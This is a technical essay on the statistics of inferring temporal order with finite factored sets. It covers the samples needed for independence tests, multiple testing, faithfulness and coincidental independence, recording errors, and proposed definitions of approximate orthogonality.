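Passing the equivalence test does not show that a pair is exactly independent. Entering the pair in O requires assuming that any real shared influence would have produced a dependence larger than the tolerance. Gao, Wang and Aragam (2025) make a similar assumption in *Optimal structure learning and conditional independence testing*, where they define the problem so that every dependence that matters for the graph has at least a fixed strength.

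For continuous variables, some such threshold is hard to avoid. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved that if a test limits false rejections for every conditionally independent continuous distribution, it has no power to detect any dependence. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) considers a weaker requirement, under which the false-rejection rate for each distribution only has to come within the allowed level as the sample grows. Every such test still has almost no power against some dependent distributions, even as the sample size goes to infinity. But Sutherland also constructs a test whose power approaches 100% whenever the dependence exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. The impossibility result doesn't apply to finite outcome sets, because the same values of Z recur in the sample, but it would apply if someone used Mayer's continuous version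 of the theory on data.

### Larger tables

Computer scientists study the same problem as part of distribution testing. They ask how many trials are enough, whatever the true distribution, to tell an independent distribution from one that is at least ε away from every independent distribution. They usually measure this distance by total variation, the smallest amount of probability you would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

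This measure is much less sensitive than the odds ratio to changes in the probability of rare outcomes. If we move one percentage point of probability from 01 to 00 in the two-bit example, 00 becomes twice as likely and the odds ratio of X and V rises to 2.25, but the total variation distance from independence is still at most 0.01. A tolerance that seems strict on one scale can therefore be lax on the other, so an analyst has to choose the scale as well as the tolerance's value.

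For a table with r rows and s columns, where r is at least s, the number of trials required is of the order of

max( r^(2/3) · s^(1/3) / ε^(4/3), √(r·s) / ε² ).

This rate comes from *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016), and later work treats it as settled. It omits a constant factor, so it shows how the required number of trials grows but can't be used to calculate that number. For a two-by-two table, the second term dominates, and halving ε quadruples the number of trials. The required number of trials grows more slowly than the number of cells, so one can test independence in a large table without estimating every cell accurately.

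Aliakbarpour and colleagues investigate whether a prediction of the distribution, perhaps from an older data set, can reduce the number of samples needed. Their test remains valid if the prediction is bad, because it has a third possible result, that the prediction was inaccurate. A good prediction shrinks the first term in the formula but leaves the second unchanged. The first term is larger only when r/s exceeds 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.1. A good prediction therefore saves samples for very lopsided tables, but this is irrelevant to the small outcome sets for which anyone could currently build a complete database.

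The number of trials needed scales differently if dependence is measured by mutual information. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) gives the optimal rate for unconditional tests up to logarithmic factors. When the variables have few values, the number of trials grows roughly as 1/ε rather than 1/ε². This is consistent with the earlier formula because, for weak dependence, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the deviation from independence, so halving the deviation still requires about four times as many trials.

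These results are for tests that must distinguish exact independence from substantial dependence and may return either verdict in between. Tolerant testing, the computer scientists' counterpart of equivalence testing, also requires the test to accept distributions that are merely close to the target, which can be much harder. *Testing Bayesian Networks* (2016) gives a lower bound of order n / log n on the number of samples needed to compare two product distributions on n coordinates with unbalanced probabilities. Although that bound is not about independence tests, it is a reason for caution in extrapolating from the two-bit example, where accepting near-independence took only slightly more trials than detecting dependence (32,000 against 29,000).

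### Why conditioning costs more

Conditioning divides the sample into groups. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out the price for two-valued X and Y and a variable Z with k values. Up to a constant factor, the number of trials is

max( k^(1/2) / ε², min( k^(7/8) / ε, k^(6/7) / ε^(8/7) ) ),

and no test can do better. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100 when there is nothing to condition on, 400 for 16 values of Z, 1,600 for 256 values and about 14,500 for 4,096 values. Since four yes-or-no variables have 16 combined values and twelve have 4,096, the cost climbs quickly with the number of variables in the condition.

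The reason lies in how their test works. For each value of Z, it estimates the square of p₀₀p₁₁ − p₀₁p₁₀, where the p's are the probabilities of the four combinations of X and Y given that value. The square is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given that value. An unbiased estimate of it takes at least four trials with the same value of Z, so values with fewer trials contribute nothing. If Z has 100 equally likely values, only about 2 of them get four or more trials in a sample of 100, compared with about 57 in a sample of 400. The test then combines the usable estimates, giving more weight to values with more trials.

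Testing whether X and Y are independent given Z is hardest when some values of Z are rare. Seyfried and colleagues compare the real distribution with an artificial one in which X and Y are independent given Z. To sample from the artificial distribution, they take two trials with the same value of Z and swap their values of X. If a value of Z has probability p, two given trials both have it with probability p², so a value that is half as likely yields only about a quarter as many pairs. They prove that their upper bound on the number of samples needed for conditional tests is optimal in some cases, and conjecture that it is optimal in the rest.

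Garrabrant's example with a third bit, T, shows the effect on a small scale. To infer that Y comes before T, the database must list X and T as orthogonal given Y. Suppose X and Y keep their usual probabilities and the hidden factor is equally likely to make T equal 0, 1 or Y. The outcome X = 0, Y = 0 was already rare, and T splits it into two outcomes with probabilities of 0.67% and 0.33%. The sum of reciprocals rises from 123.5 to 456, and detecting an odds ratio of 1.2 between X and T when Y = 0 takes about 108,000 trials in total.

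### Many tests on the same counts

Eight outcomes give 49,413 distinct tests, and at the 5% level these falsely reject, on average, about 50 of every thousand true independences. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A result then has to be 4.89 standard errors from zero to count as a dependence, instead of 1.96. For a table like that of X and V, the number of trials needed to detect an odds ratio of 1.2 rises from 29,000 to about 122,000. This is only about a fourfold increase because the threshold grows very slowly with the number of tests.

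However, correcting only the ordinary tests reduces false findings of dependence by making rejections rarer, so an analyst who treats every non-rejection as independence will put more false entries in O. The equivalence tests need their own correction, which raises the number of trials required for a tolerance of 1.2 from 32,000 to about 135,000.

A popular alternative to Bonferroni is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are wrong. This works well for a list of candidate genes, where a few false positives do little harm, but a single false premise can make a deduction fail. Averin and colleagues similarly point out that controlling the rate for individual tests does not guarantee an accurate causal graph.

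The tests also share their data. If 00 happens to turn up 20 times in 1,000 trials instead of 10, the tables for X with Y, X with V, and Y with V all change. The Bonferroni correction remains valid under such overlap, but it is stricter than necessary when all the tests depend on only seven free parameters. The analyst can instead compute a single 95% confidence region for the whole distribution and take each odds ratio's range from it. In large samples, each interval then extends 3.75 standard errors on each side of the estimate, however many odds ratios the analyst examines. The two-by-two test then needs about 78,000 trials instead of 122,000.

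Gao and colleagues study an algorithm for learning poly-forests, a simple class of causal graphs with at most one path between any two nodes. The algorithm conditions on at most one variable at a time. The number of trials it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, so going from 10 variables to 1,000 triples it. For Gaussian variables, halving the weakest dependence quadruples the number of trials. The guarantee does not carry over to the partitions of an outcome set, which do not form a poly-forest because many of them are functions of one another. It still suggests that weak dependences and large conditioning sets are a bigger obstacle than the number of tests.

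### Outcomes that never appear

These calculations assume that the sample contains enough of every outcome. Suppose 100 trials of the two-bit example give 01 ten times, 11 ten times, 10 eighty times and 00 never. In this sample, V is 1 whenever X is 0, which looks like a deterministic rule. The observed odds ratio is 0, so its logarithm is minus infinity, and the standard error formula divides by zero.

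The chi-square statistic is 1.23, so that test does not reject independence. But if the analyst takes the outcome set from the sample, only three outcomes remain. Independence requires four, so the analyst puts X and V into N without a test, and then cannot recover the correct order, however careful the other tests are.

We can avoid this by fixing the outcome set before looking at the data and treating an empty cell as a small unknown probability. If an outcome does not appear in n trials, a 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, so here 00 could have a probability as high as 3%. A common correction, which adds half a trial to each cell, gives an odds ratio of 0.37 with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 6.7. The wide interval fairly reflects how little we can learn from the sample. It takes about 460 trials to have a 99% chance of seeing 00 at least once.

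A rare outcome will eventually appear with enough trials, but while an outcome is missing, more trials only lower the upper bound on its probability and never prove it impossible. Giving every empty cell a small probability is not always right either, because some processes follow deterministic rules. Someone has to use knowledge of the process to decide which outcomes can occur.

A value that never appears in the sample causes the reverse mistake. If an alarm goes off in one trial out of a thousand on average, there is a 37% chance that it never goes off in 1,000 trials. The variable "alarm" then looks constant, and a constant is independent of everything, including itself. An analyst who accepted this independence would record the alarm in O as orthogonal to every other variable, including whatever sets it off.

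## Whether an observed independence reflects structure or coincidence

More trials can make an analyst surer that two variables are independent, but they don't show whether the independence comes from structure or from probabilities that happen to balance. The analyst has to assume faithfulness to enter the independence in O, the list of orthogonal triples. Garrabrant phrases this assumption as the distribution being in general position, or free of special coincidences.

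### Fair coins

Let X and Y be two fair coins, each a factor, and let V be their exclusive-or. For each pair of these variables, all four combinations of values have probability 1/4, so all three pairs are independent. If the analyst enters all three pairs in O, no model fits the database, because at most one of the pairs can be orthogonal.

Only the independence of X and Y is structural. V is independent of each coin by coincidence, because the other coin is fair. If both coins land on 0 with probability 51%, both coincidental independences disappear, whereas biasing a single coin removes only one of them.

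A 51% coin gives X and V an odds ratio of 1.08, and an analyst needs about 20,000 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. With far fewer trials, the analyst will usually fail to distinguish the coin from a fair one.

At least the contradiction warns the analyst that something is wrong. To see when such a warning occurs, call the probabilities of the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 a, b, c and d, and assume that none is zero. Then:

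- X and Y are independent when ad = bc.
- X and V are independent when ac = bd.
- Y and V are independent when ab = cd.

If the first two equations both hold, then a = b and c = d, so Y and V are both fair coins. The same reasoning works for the other combinations, so two or more of the pairs are independent only if at least two of the three variables are fair.

The one-time pad relies on a coincidental independence. The sender combines each message bit X with a random key bit Y and transmits the result, V. Because the key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, V is independent of X, and an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message. An analyst who recorded only this independence could use the two-bit proof to conclude that the message comes strictly before the key, although neither depends on the other. The analyst could catch the mistake by also recording that X and Y are independent.

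Fair coins also arise from ordinary data processing. A reader of Garrabrant's introductory talk gave the example of whether a person is above median height and whether they are above median age. Each is true of half the population, so V is independent of both, however closely height and age are related. If the analyst splits a sample at its own medians, the counts satisfy these independences exactly, and collecting more data doesn't change this.

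A consistency check cannot detect a single coincidence. When a = 1%, b = 9%, c = 81% and d = 9%, only the equation ac = bd holds, and the resulting database is consistent whether or not X and V depend on separate factors.

### Independence throughout a region

Strong completeness, a result of Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, gives the assumption some support. If X and Y are independent given Z at every distribution in an open region, however small, then they are orthogonal given Z. A region is open if, for each distribution in it, it also contains all the permitted distributions sufficiently close to that one.

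Independence requires the joint probability to equal the product of the marginal probabilities. The difference between the two is a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors, and a polynomial that is zero throughout an open set is zero everywhere. For the two coins, the permitted distributions form a square with P(X=0) on one axis and P(Y=0) on the other. Inside the square, X and V are independent only on the line P(Y=0) = 1/2. Any disc around a point on that line, however small, also contains points where they are dependent.

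A sample comes from a single distribution, and independence in a single distribution proves nothing about structure. However, strong completeness shows that if two variables are not orthogonal, the distributions that make them independent have measure zero. Someone who picked the probabilities of the factors at random from a continuous density would have probability zero of picking such a distribution.

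An analyst who can observe the process under changing conditions can use the theorem more directly. If the probabilities of the factors drift from month to month and X and V stay independent, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But the drift has to affect the probabilities that a coincidence would depend on. If only the bias of X changed, for example, X would stay independent of V as long as Y remained fair.

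### A program that draws Y first

*Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (Wache, 2022) explains the two-bit inference to a wider audience. In the comments, one reader who could not see how raw probabilities could reveal a direction wrote a short program that determines Y before X. It sets Y to 1 with probability 18%. If Y is 1, it sets X by a fair coin flip, and if Y is 0, it sets X to 0 with probability 1/82. A million runs gave the distribution from the example, up to noise, even though Y influences X in the program.

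The program shows that the distribution alone does not prove X comes before Y. The three factors of its factored set are Y, the coin flip and the 1/82 draw. The history of Y contains only the factor Y, and the history of X contains all three, so Y is strictly before X, the reverse of what the two-bit proof concludes. The proof is valid, but its premise that X and V are orthogonal is false here.

Wache agreed that Y causes X in the program, and replied that such settings have measure zero. We can check this by writing r for the probability that Y is 1, s for the probability that X is 0 when Y is 1, and t for the probability that X is 0 when Y is 0. X and V are independent only if

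(1 − r)² · t(1 − t) = r² · s(1 − s).

With r = 18% and s = 1/2, t must be 1/82 or 81/82. Raising r to 20% without changing the rest of the program lowers the odds ratio of X and V from 1 to 0.77. If X and V are separate factors, changing the bias of either one leaves them independent. Her reply therefore correctly describes programs that draw Y first, and the reader accepted that his example was a fine-tuned coincidence.

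Another commenter objected that independence itself has measure zero, which is also correct and reveals a gap in the reply. The distributions on four outcomes fill a three-dimensional region, and those with ac = bd form a surface inside it. Anyone who starts with a continuous density over the whole region therefore gives zero probability to X and V being independent, whether through structure or coincidence. The measure-zero argument favors structure only if one has already given positive probability to a process in which X and V are separate factors.

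A further objection concerned variables that the analyst constructs. Theorems show that faithfulness holds with probability 1 in linear models with randomly drawn coefficients, but it is unclear why they should apply to V, a function of X and Y that somebody chose for a purpose. The commenter gave the example of a variable X with two exact copies. X is independent of one copy given the other, but the graph with arrows from X to each copy does not imply this independence.

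This is a strong objection to the causal graphs that Wache had drawn to check the result, and she admitted she was unsure how to treat them. It is weaker against factored sets, where an exact copy of X is the same partition as X and its history given X is empty, so the independence in the example counts as structural. The same theorem covers V and every other function of the outcome, and only the probabilities of the factors need to be in general position. However, the objection is still a good reason to be suspicious of constructing variables in bulk, because every extra variable is another chance for a coincidence.

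The same commenter later wrote that someone still had to show that faithfulness was reasonable in this example. Strong completeness, published two years after Wache's post, makes the measure-zero half of the argument precise but doesn't give a reason to expect separate factors.

### A Bayesian comparison

Another suggestion from the comments was to track an analyst's beliefs as data accumulate. If the beliefs concentrate on an independence, the analyst should prefer the structures under which that independence had nonzero prior probability. One can do this for the two-bit example by comparing two models.

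- In the product model, X and V are independent factors. It has two parameters, the probabilities that X and V are 0, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
- The unrestricted model allows any distribution on the four outcomes and treats them all as equally likely. It has three free parameters, and it covers programs that draw Y first.

The evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over all the values its parameters could take. Let x₀ and x₁ be the number of trials with each value of X, v₀ and v₁ the same for V, and n₀₀ to n₁₁ the counts of the four outcomes. Dividing the evidence for the product model by the evidence for the unrestricted one gives

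x₀! x₁! v₀! v₁! (n + 3)! ÷ (6 · (n + 1)!² · n₀₀! n₀₁! n₁₀! n₁₁!).

For the sample of 1,000 trials in which 00, 01, 10 and 11 occurred 14, 86, 814 and 86 times, the ratio is 8.4. An analyst who thought the two models equally likely beforehand would now give the product model a probability of 89%. One who had given it a 1% chance would now give it about 8%, and one who had given it no chance would still give it none, whatever the data.

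When X and V are each 0 about a tenth of the time, the ratio in a large sample is roughly

0.74 · √n · e^(−G²/2),

where G² is the likelihood-ratio statistic for X and V. The square root appears because the unrestricted model spreads its bets over all odds ratios. As the sample grows, the range of odds ratios that agree with the data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the unrestricted model has wasted more and more of its probability elsewhere. If X and V are truly independent, G² stays small and the ratio keeps growing with √n.

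| Trials | Ratio if the counts match independence exactly | Largest observed odds ratio that still favors independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 74 | 1.35 |
| 100,000 | 234 | 1.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 739 | 1.04 |

This is a reasonable answer to the objection that independence has measure zero. The simpler model rules out almost every distribution, so data that agree with it count as evidence for it. But that evidence grows slowly, since a hundred times as many trials only multiply the ratio by ten. Variables that are nearly independent by coincidence also produce the same evidence until the sample is large enough to reveal their dependence.

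Suppose the true odds ratio of X and V is 1.2, so they are dependent and the product model is false. Counts in the expected proportions still favor the product model by 19 to 1 with 1,000 trials and by 16 to 1 with 10,000. They start to favor dependence only at about 33,000 trials, after which the odds against the product model grow exponentially, reaching 9,000 to 1 at 100,000 trials. In general, the comparison can favor the wrong model whenever the logarithm of the odds ratio is within a few multiples of 1/√n of zero, where n is the number of trials.

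The result also depends on the unrestricted model's prior over distributions. A uniform prior makes strong dependences common. An analyst who thinks weak dependences are more typical should put more prior probability near independence, and doubling the density there halves the ratio.

### How common near-coincidences are

A distribution chosen at random has zero probability of showing an exact independence by coincidence, but it may come close to one. If all distributions on four outcomes are equally likely, a given pair such as X and V has an odds ratio between 1/1.2 and 1.2 about 6% of the time, and at least one of the three pairs does about 17% of the time. With a tolerance of 1.2 and plenty of data, an analyst would therefore find an orthogonality, and infer an order from it, in about one in six distributions that have no such structure.

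The problem is much worse with eight outcomes. Under the same assumption, an average of about 330 of the 5,103 eligible pairs of two-valued variables fall within a tolerance of 1.2, and about 18 fall within 1.01, although none is exactly independent. The tolerance has to be about 1.0005 to bring the average below one, and checking pairs that closely would take billions of trials. An analyst who tests every pair should therefore expect false entries in O, and probably contradictions among them.

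Researchers have studied the same difficulty for causal graphs. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how much of the space of possible models lies close to a coincidence. Their simplest example has three variables with normally distributed, independent noise terms ε:

X₁ = ε₁
X₂ = a₁₂X₁ + ε₂
X₃ = a₁₃X₁ + a₂₃X₂ + ε₃.

The graph joins every pair by an arrow, so it implies no independences. But X₁ influences X₃ both directly and through X₂, and when a₁₃ = −a₁₂a₂₃ the two influences cancel, making X₁ and X₃ independent. Similarly, X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₃ when a₁₂ = a₁₃a₂₃. The PC algorithm, a standard method for learning graphs from independence tests, would then wrongly delete the arrow between X₁ and X₂.

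There are six such equations, one for each pair of variables with and without conditioning on the third. Each describes a surface in the cube of possible weights, where every weight lies between −1 and 1. The surfaces have no volume, but sampling error makes weights near a surface hard to distinguish from weights on it. Uhler and colleagues call a distribution λ-strong-faithful if every conditional or unconditional correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. In the three-variable example, about 6% of the cube fails this condition for λ = 0.01. With 10,000 trials, a correlation of 0.01 is about one standard error from zero.

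The share grows with the number of variables and arrows, because there are more surfaces and they become more curved. Uhler and colleagues found that it can be surprisingly large for graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbors each, even at λ = 0.01. They also point out that the problem disappears if one already knows the temporal order of the variables, because one then needs to test only whether each weight is zero, and cancellations can't affect that test. This solution isn't available when the goal is to infer the order.

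How worrying such results are depends on whether weights in real systems resemble uniform random draws. Real influences may tend to be stronger than such draws, which would make near-coincidences rarer. But some systems are tuned to produce cancellations. A good thermostat makes the indoor temperature almost independent of the outdoor temperature, even though cold weather cools the house. The measure-zero argument requires that nothing has tuned the probabilities, which is a poor assumption for control systems, living organisms and ciphers.

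Near-coincidences also limit the guarantees any method can offer. James Robins and coauthors showed in 2003 that many causal discovery algorithms, including PC, are pointwise but not uniformly consistent under faithfulness. For each faithful distribution, the chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows. But no single sample size is enough for all of them, because some faithful distributions are arbitrarily close to unfaithful ones. The same problem occurs in the two-bit example, where for any number of trials there is a dependence too weak to detect.

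Strong faithfulness removes this obstacle by assuming that such weak dependences don't occur. Zhang and Spirtes defined it, and *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) shows that it makes uniform consistency possible for any positive λ. However, the assumption excludes a set of distributions with positive volume. Zhang and Spirtes caution that reducing λ may not make this volume arbitrarily small if the parameters are unbounded. With finitely many outcomes, the parameters are probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the excluded share does shrink. In the two-bit case, it falls from 17% at a tolerance of 1.2 to 9% at 1.1 and 1% at 1.01, but verifying a tolerance of 1.01 takes millions of trials.

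Methods that don't test independences one at a time may avoid part of the problem. Uhler and colleagues mention penalized maximum likelihood, which fits whole graphs and penalizes complexity. Its guarantees don't require strong faithfulness, but they do require a different condition on the strength of the influences, and it is hard to tell which condition is weaker.

### Probabilities of one half

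Garrabrant raised a different worry on Filan's podcast, AXRP. Someone with no reason to prefer any of several possibilities will often give them equal probabilities. This leads to simple fractions such as 1/2 and 1/4, which produce independences that don't come from orthogonality. He remarked that neither his framework nor Pearl's treats rational probabilities as something that just happens.

Independences cannot single out a structure when all outcomes are equally likely. With sixteen such outcomes, every one of the 181,880,899,201 factorizations of the outcome set fits the distribution, compared with 15 for four coins with unrelated biases. In the equally likely case, the independences reflect the analyst's ignorance or the evenness of the process.

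The problem comes from the particular fractions that indifference and symmetry tend to produce. For a given model and a finite outcome set, there are only finitely many coincidences to avoid, and most rational numbers avoid them. For example, the rational probabilities 1%, 9%, 81% and 9% satisfy only one of the three independence equations. A requirement of general position therefore does not exclude every probability a computer could assign, although Filan suggested it might, because a computer can output only countably many numbers.

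Garrabrant's tentative remedy is to add a group of symmetries to the factored set. A symmetry might swap two factors, or two parts within a factor, and the permitted distributions would be those that stay the same under every swap in the group. For a string of five bits, a factored set with one factor per bit allows each bit to have its own bias. Adding swaps of any two positions forces all five biases to be equal, and adding the swap of 0 and 1 makes every bit fair. Fairness is then part of the model's structure and no longer looks like a coincidence.

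Garrabrant did not expect the fundamental theorem to carry over to a restricted family of distributions, at least not in the same form. In the two-coin example, if a symmetry makes Y fair, X is independent of V in every permitted distribution, but the history of V still contains X. So independence throughout the family no longer implies orthogonality.

Symmetries that only swap positions cause the same failure under conditioning. Take three coins with the same unknown bias, and consider only the trials in which the first two differ. The results 01 and 10 are equally likely whatever the bias, so the first coin is fair in these trials. (John von Neumann used this to get fair flips from a biased coin.) The exclusive-or of the first and third coins is therefore independent of the third coin in every permitted distribution, even though it is computed partly from that coin.

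A symmetric theory would need a new definition of orthogonality that accounts for these cases, and a new way to infer order from it. Garrabrant told Filan that he was not sure what would happen to inference in such a system. Of the extensions they discussed, he thought he was most likely to work on this one, because he saw possible uses for it in modeling agents that reason about themselves.

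## Recording errors and definitions of approximate orthogonality

The calculations so far assume that the two bits are always recorded correctly. Sampling error shrinks as the number of trials grows, but the rate of recording errors stays the same, and a larger sample only makes their effect easier to detect. In the two-bit example, how much harm these errors do depends on which bit they affect.

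### Which bit gets miswritten

To simplify the algebra, we code the value 0 as +1 and the value 1 as −1. Exclusive-or then becomes multiplication, so v = xy and y = xv. Since X and V are each 0 in 10% of trials, x and v both average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Recording multiplies the true value by e, which is −1 in the 5% of trials with an error and +1 otherwise, so e averages 0.9. We assume that e is independent of x and v.

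Suppose first that the errors affect only the second bit. The analyst records y′ = ye and recomputes the exclusive-or from the recorded bits:

v′ = xy′ = xye = ve.

V′ depends only on v and e, which are both independent of x, so X and V′ are exactly independent. The probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11 become 1.4%, 8.6%, 77.4% and 12.6%. The two-bit proof correctly places X before the recorded second bit, since the error is one more source of randomness in that bit.

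Now suppose the errors affect only the first bit. The analyst records x′ = xe and computes

v′ = x′y = xey = ve.

Both x′ and v′ now contain e. Because e² = 1, their product is xv, which averages 0.64. Each averages −0.8 × 0.9 = −0.72, so their product would average 0.5184 if they were independent. The covariance is therefore 0.64 − 0.5184 = 0.1216. Each has variance 1 − 0.5184 = 0.4816, so their correlation is 0.1216 / 0.4816 ≈ 0.25.

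The outcome probabilities are now 5%, 9%, 77% and 9%. The outcome 00 is five times as common as before, mostly because a twentieth of the many 10s end up in the records as 00. Even a low error rate has a noticeable effect:

| Errors in the first bit | Odds ratio of X′ and V′ | Correlation | Trials for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.08 | 0.007 | 160,000 |
| 1% | 1.78 | 0.066 | 1,800 |
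| 5% | 4.75 | 0.25 | 125 |

With a couple of dozen trials and a 5% error rate, an analyst will usually miss the dependence, and may then treat X′ and V′ as orthogonal and infer the order. With a few hundred trials, the test almost always puts the pair in N. All three pairs are then dependent, so the analyst can't infer an order. An equivalence test with a tolerance of 1.2 could still accept the pair, but only if the error rate is below about one in 400.

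In general, the covariance is E[x] · E[v] · (1 − E[e]²), where E stands for the average. It is zero when X or V is fair, so this test does not detect the errors in that case. But fair bits also give rise to coincidental independences.

The exact theory gives the right answer about the recorded bits. If E is the factor that decides whether an error occurs, the history of X′ is {X, E} and the history of Y is {X, V}. The recorded first bit is not before the second, because it depends on E, which has no effect on the second. The true first bit is before the second, but it is not a partition of the recorded outcomes.

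### A model with a factor for the error

Garrabrant's factored set models allow hidden structure, so an analyst can include E. The set S then has eight elements, two for each recorded outcome. This model fits the data, and we can solve for its parameters. The averages of x′, v′ and y are E[x]E[e], E[v]E[e] and E[x]E[v], so

E[e]² = (average of x′) × (average of v′) / (average of y) = 0.5184 / 0.64 = 0.81.

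This gives E[e] = 0.9, which is the correct error rate of 5%, and the correct 10% for X and V follows.

However, the fit is weak evidence for the model. The model has three free parameters, and the space of distributions on four outcomes has three dimensions, so there is no equality to test. Inference from dimension alone needs a model with fewer parameters than dimensions. This model requires only that the product of the three averages be positive and that each average be at least as large in absolute value as the product of the other two. Many distributions that have nothing to do with recording errors satisfy these inequalities.

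The model doesn't determine an order among the recorded variables either. Each of X′, V′ and Y combines two of the three hidden factors, and any two of these variables share one factor, so none is before another. The three factors play symmetrical roles, so the analyst can identify one of them as the error only by relying on the belief that errors are rare.

Measuring the instrument's error rate separately can restore the test. If trials on known bits show a 5% error rate, the model predicts that the averages of x′ and v′ multiply to 0.81 times the average of y, which can be checked against the data. The calibration has to be accurate, because correcting for a 4% rate when the true rate is 5% would leave a correlation of 0.07 between the corrected variables, about as much as an uncorrected error rate of 1% produces. If the instrument misreads 0s and 1s at different rates, the model needs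 a fourth parameter. Recording the first bit twice, with independent instruments, would also help, because it doubles the number of outcomes and adds only one parameter.

### Why slight influences count in full

A variable's history contains every factor that can affect the variable's value, however rarely. If a gust of wind flips one reading in a billion, the wind is in the reading's history. The definition doesn't depend on probabilities because the fundamental theorem has to hold for every permitted distribution, including those in which strong gusts are common.

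Conditioning is just as sensitive. If we roll two fair 1,000-sided dice and learn only that they did not both land on 1, we exclude one of a million combinations, but the remaining 999,999 don't form a rectangle. Each die's history therefore expands to include both dice, and the dice are no longer orthogonal. This creates a dependence of about 1.4 millionths of a bit, and we would need around three million trials to become fairly confident that the missing combination was impossible.

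If every process in the world disturbs every other a little, no two varying quantities are exactly orthogonal, and the exact theory never infers an order. Garrabrant acknowledges a similar problem for agents. An agent that sees a coin land heads may simplify its decision by assuming that its choice has no effect on the worlds where the coin landed tails. He writes that this assumption might be only approximately true, but he doesn't define approximate orthogonality.

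### Thresholds on mutual information

One natural proposal is to call X and Y nearly orthogonal given Z if their conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is below some threshold. This quantity is the average number of bits of information X provides about Y when Z is known. It is a well-established measure of dependence. *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (Richardson, Peters and Halpern, 2025) uses it to measure how far a distribution is from a conditional independence, and *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (Kenig and Suciu, 2018) uses it to measure how nearly a database satisfies a constraint.

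In the recording example, I(X′; V′) is 0.037 bits at an error rate of 5% and 0.0028 bits at 1%. With a threshold of 0.01 bits, X′ and V′ would therefore count as approximately orthogonal at the 1% error rate but not at 5%.

Mutual information depends only on the distribution, not on its underlying structure. In the one-time pad, for example, the message and the ciphertext have zero mutual information, so they would count as orthogonal at any threshold. Taking the largest mutual information over all permitted distributions, as the fundamental theorem suggests, could exclude such coincidences, but it would also remove the tolerance for recording errors. If X and V never vary and E is a fair coin, then X′ and V′ each reveal E completely, and their mutual information is one bit. An analyst would therefore have to limit the distributions, for example to those with an error rate of at most 5%.

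### Leaving weak factors out of histories

Another proposal is to change the definition of a variable's history so that it includes only the factors that matter enough. In the study of Boolean functions, the influence of an input is the probability that changing it changes the output. For factors whose values are not equally likely, we can instead use the probability that the variable changes when we redraw the factor's value at random. Engineers use a related measure, variance-based sensitivity, to find which inputs of a simulation account for most of the variation in its output. Both measures are standard in their fields, but using them to define histories is only a natural extension.

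Redrawing E changes X′ with probability 2 × 5% × 95% = 9.5%, and changes V′ with the same probability. Redrawing X changes X′ with probability 2 × 10% × 90% = 18%. With a threshold of 10%, the history of X′ is {X}, that of V′ is {V}, and that of Y is {X, V}. X′ and V′ are then orthogonal and X′ is before Y, as we want. The definition also works for the encrypted message. Redrawing the message bit changes the ciphertext whenever the new bit differs from the old one, so the message stays in the ciphertext's history even when the key is fair.

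E looks more important on a variance scale, where it accounts for 25% of the variance of x′ by itself and 39% if we include its interaction with X. As with tests of independence, we have to choose a scale as well as a threshold.

With these reduced histories, the history of a pair of variables can be larger than the union of their separate histories. Suppose a factor has ten equally likely values, and ten variables each indicate whether it takes one particular value. Redrawing the factor changes each variable with probability 18%, but it changes at least one of them with probability 90%. With a threshold of 20%, each variable on its own has an empty history and counts as a constant, though together they determine the factor's value.

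The failure is limited because a factor's influence on a pair of variables is at most the sum of its influences on each. In the two-bit proof, Y and V together determine X, so any factor with an influence above 20% on X has an influence above 10% on Y or V. The argument therefore works if we double the threshold. In a long proof, we may have to raise the threshold many times.

A variable can also lose its whole history. For example, redrawing one of 1,001 fair coins changes the majority result only about 1.3% of the time, so with a threshold of 5% the majority result has an empty history. It would then be orthogonal to everything, including itself, even though it is as unpredictable as a single fair coin.

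We could instead define the history as the smallest set of factors that predicts the variable with at most a given error rate. When the variable is the majority result of the coins, this would correctly include many of them. But there may be no single smallest set. Suppose a bit A passes through two clerks who each flip it 5% of the time, and let B and C record whether the first and second clerk flip it. A and B together predict the final record with 95% accuracy, and so do A and C, but A alone is only 90.5% accurate. If we allow an error rate of 6%, both pairs qualify, but their intersection, A alone, does not.

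In the exact theory, if two sets of factors each determine a variable, their intersection also determines it. The counterpart in Richardson and colleagues' framework is that a variable determined by each of two independent mechanisms must be constant. An approximate version holds for variance. Because the factors are independent, a variable's variance splits into pieces, one for each group of factors acting together. Any piece that the intersection does not include is also missing from at least one of the two sets. The variance that the intersection leaves unexplained is therefore at most the sum of what the two sets leave unexplained, so the tolerance grows predictably with each intersection.

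### Measuring the shared factors by their entropy

A less drastic change keeps exact histories and measures how much randomness two variables share. Under this definition, X and Y are nearly orthogonal if the factors that appear in both histories have total entropy below a threshold. Entropy is the average information in a variable, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and less for a biased one. This is also only a natural proposal, but several useful properties follow directly from the definitions.

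Given the values of all the factors they share, X and Y depend on separate remaining factors and are independent, so their mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the shared factors. X′ and V′ share only E, which has an entropy of 0.286 bits, and their mutual information is 0.037 bits.

Approximate orthogonality extends to unions because the bounds add. If X shares at most 0.1 bits with Y and at most 0.1 bits with Z, it shares at most 0.2 bits with the pair. A graded version of "before" measures the entropy of the factors in X's history that are missing from Y's, and these amounts also add up along a chain of variables.

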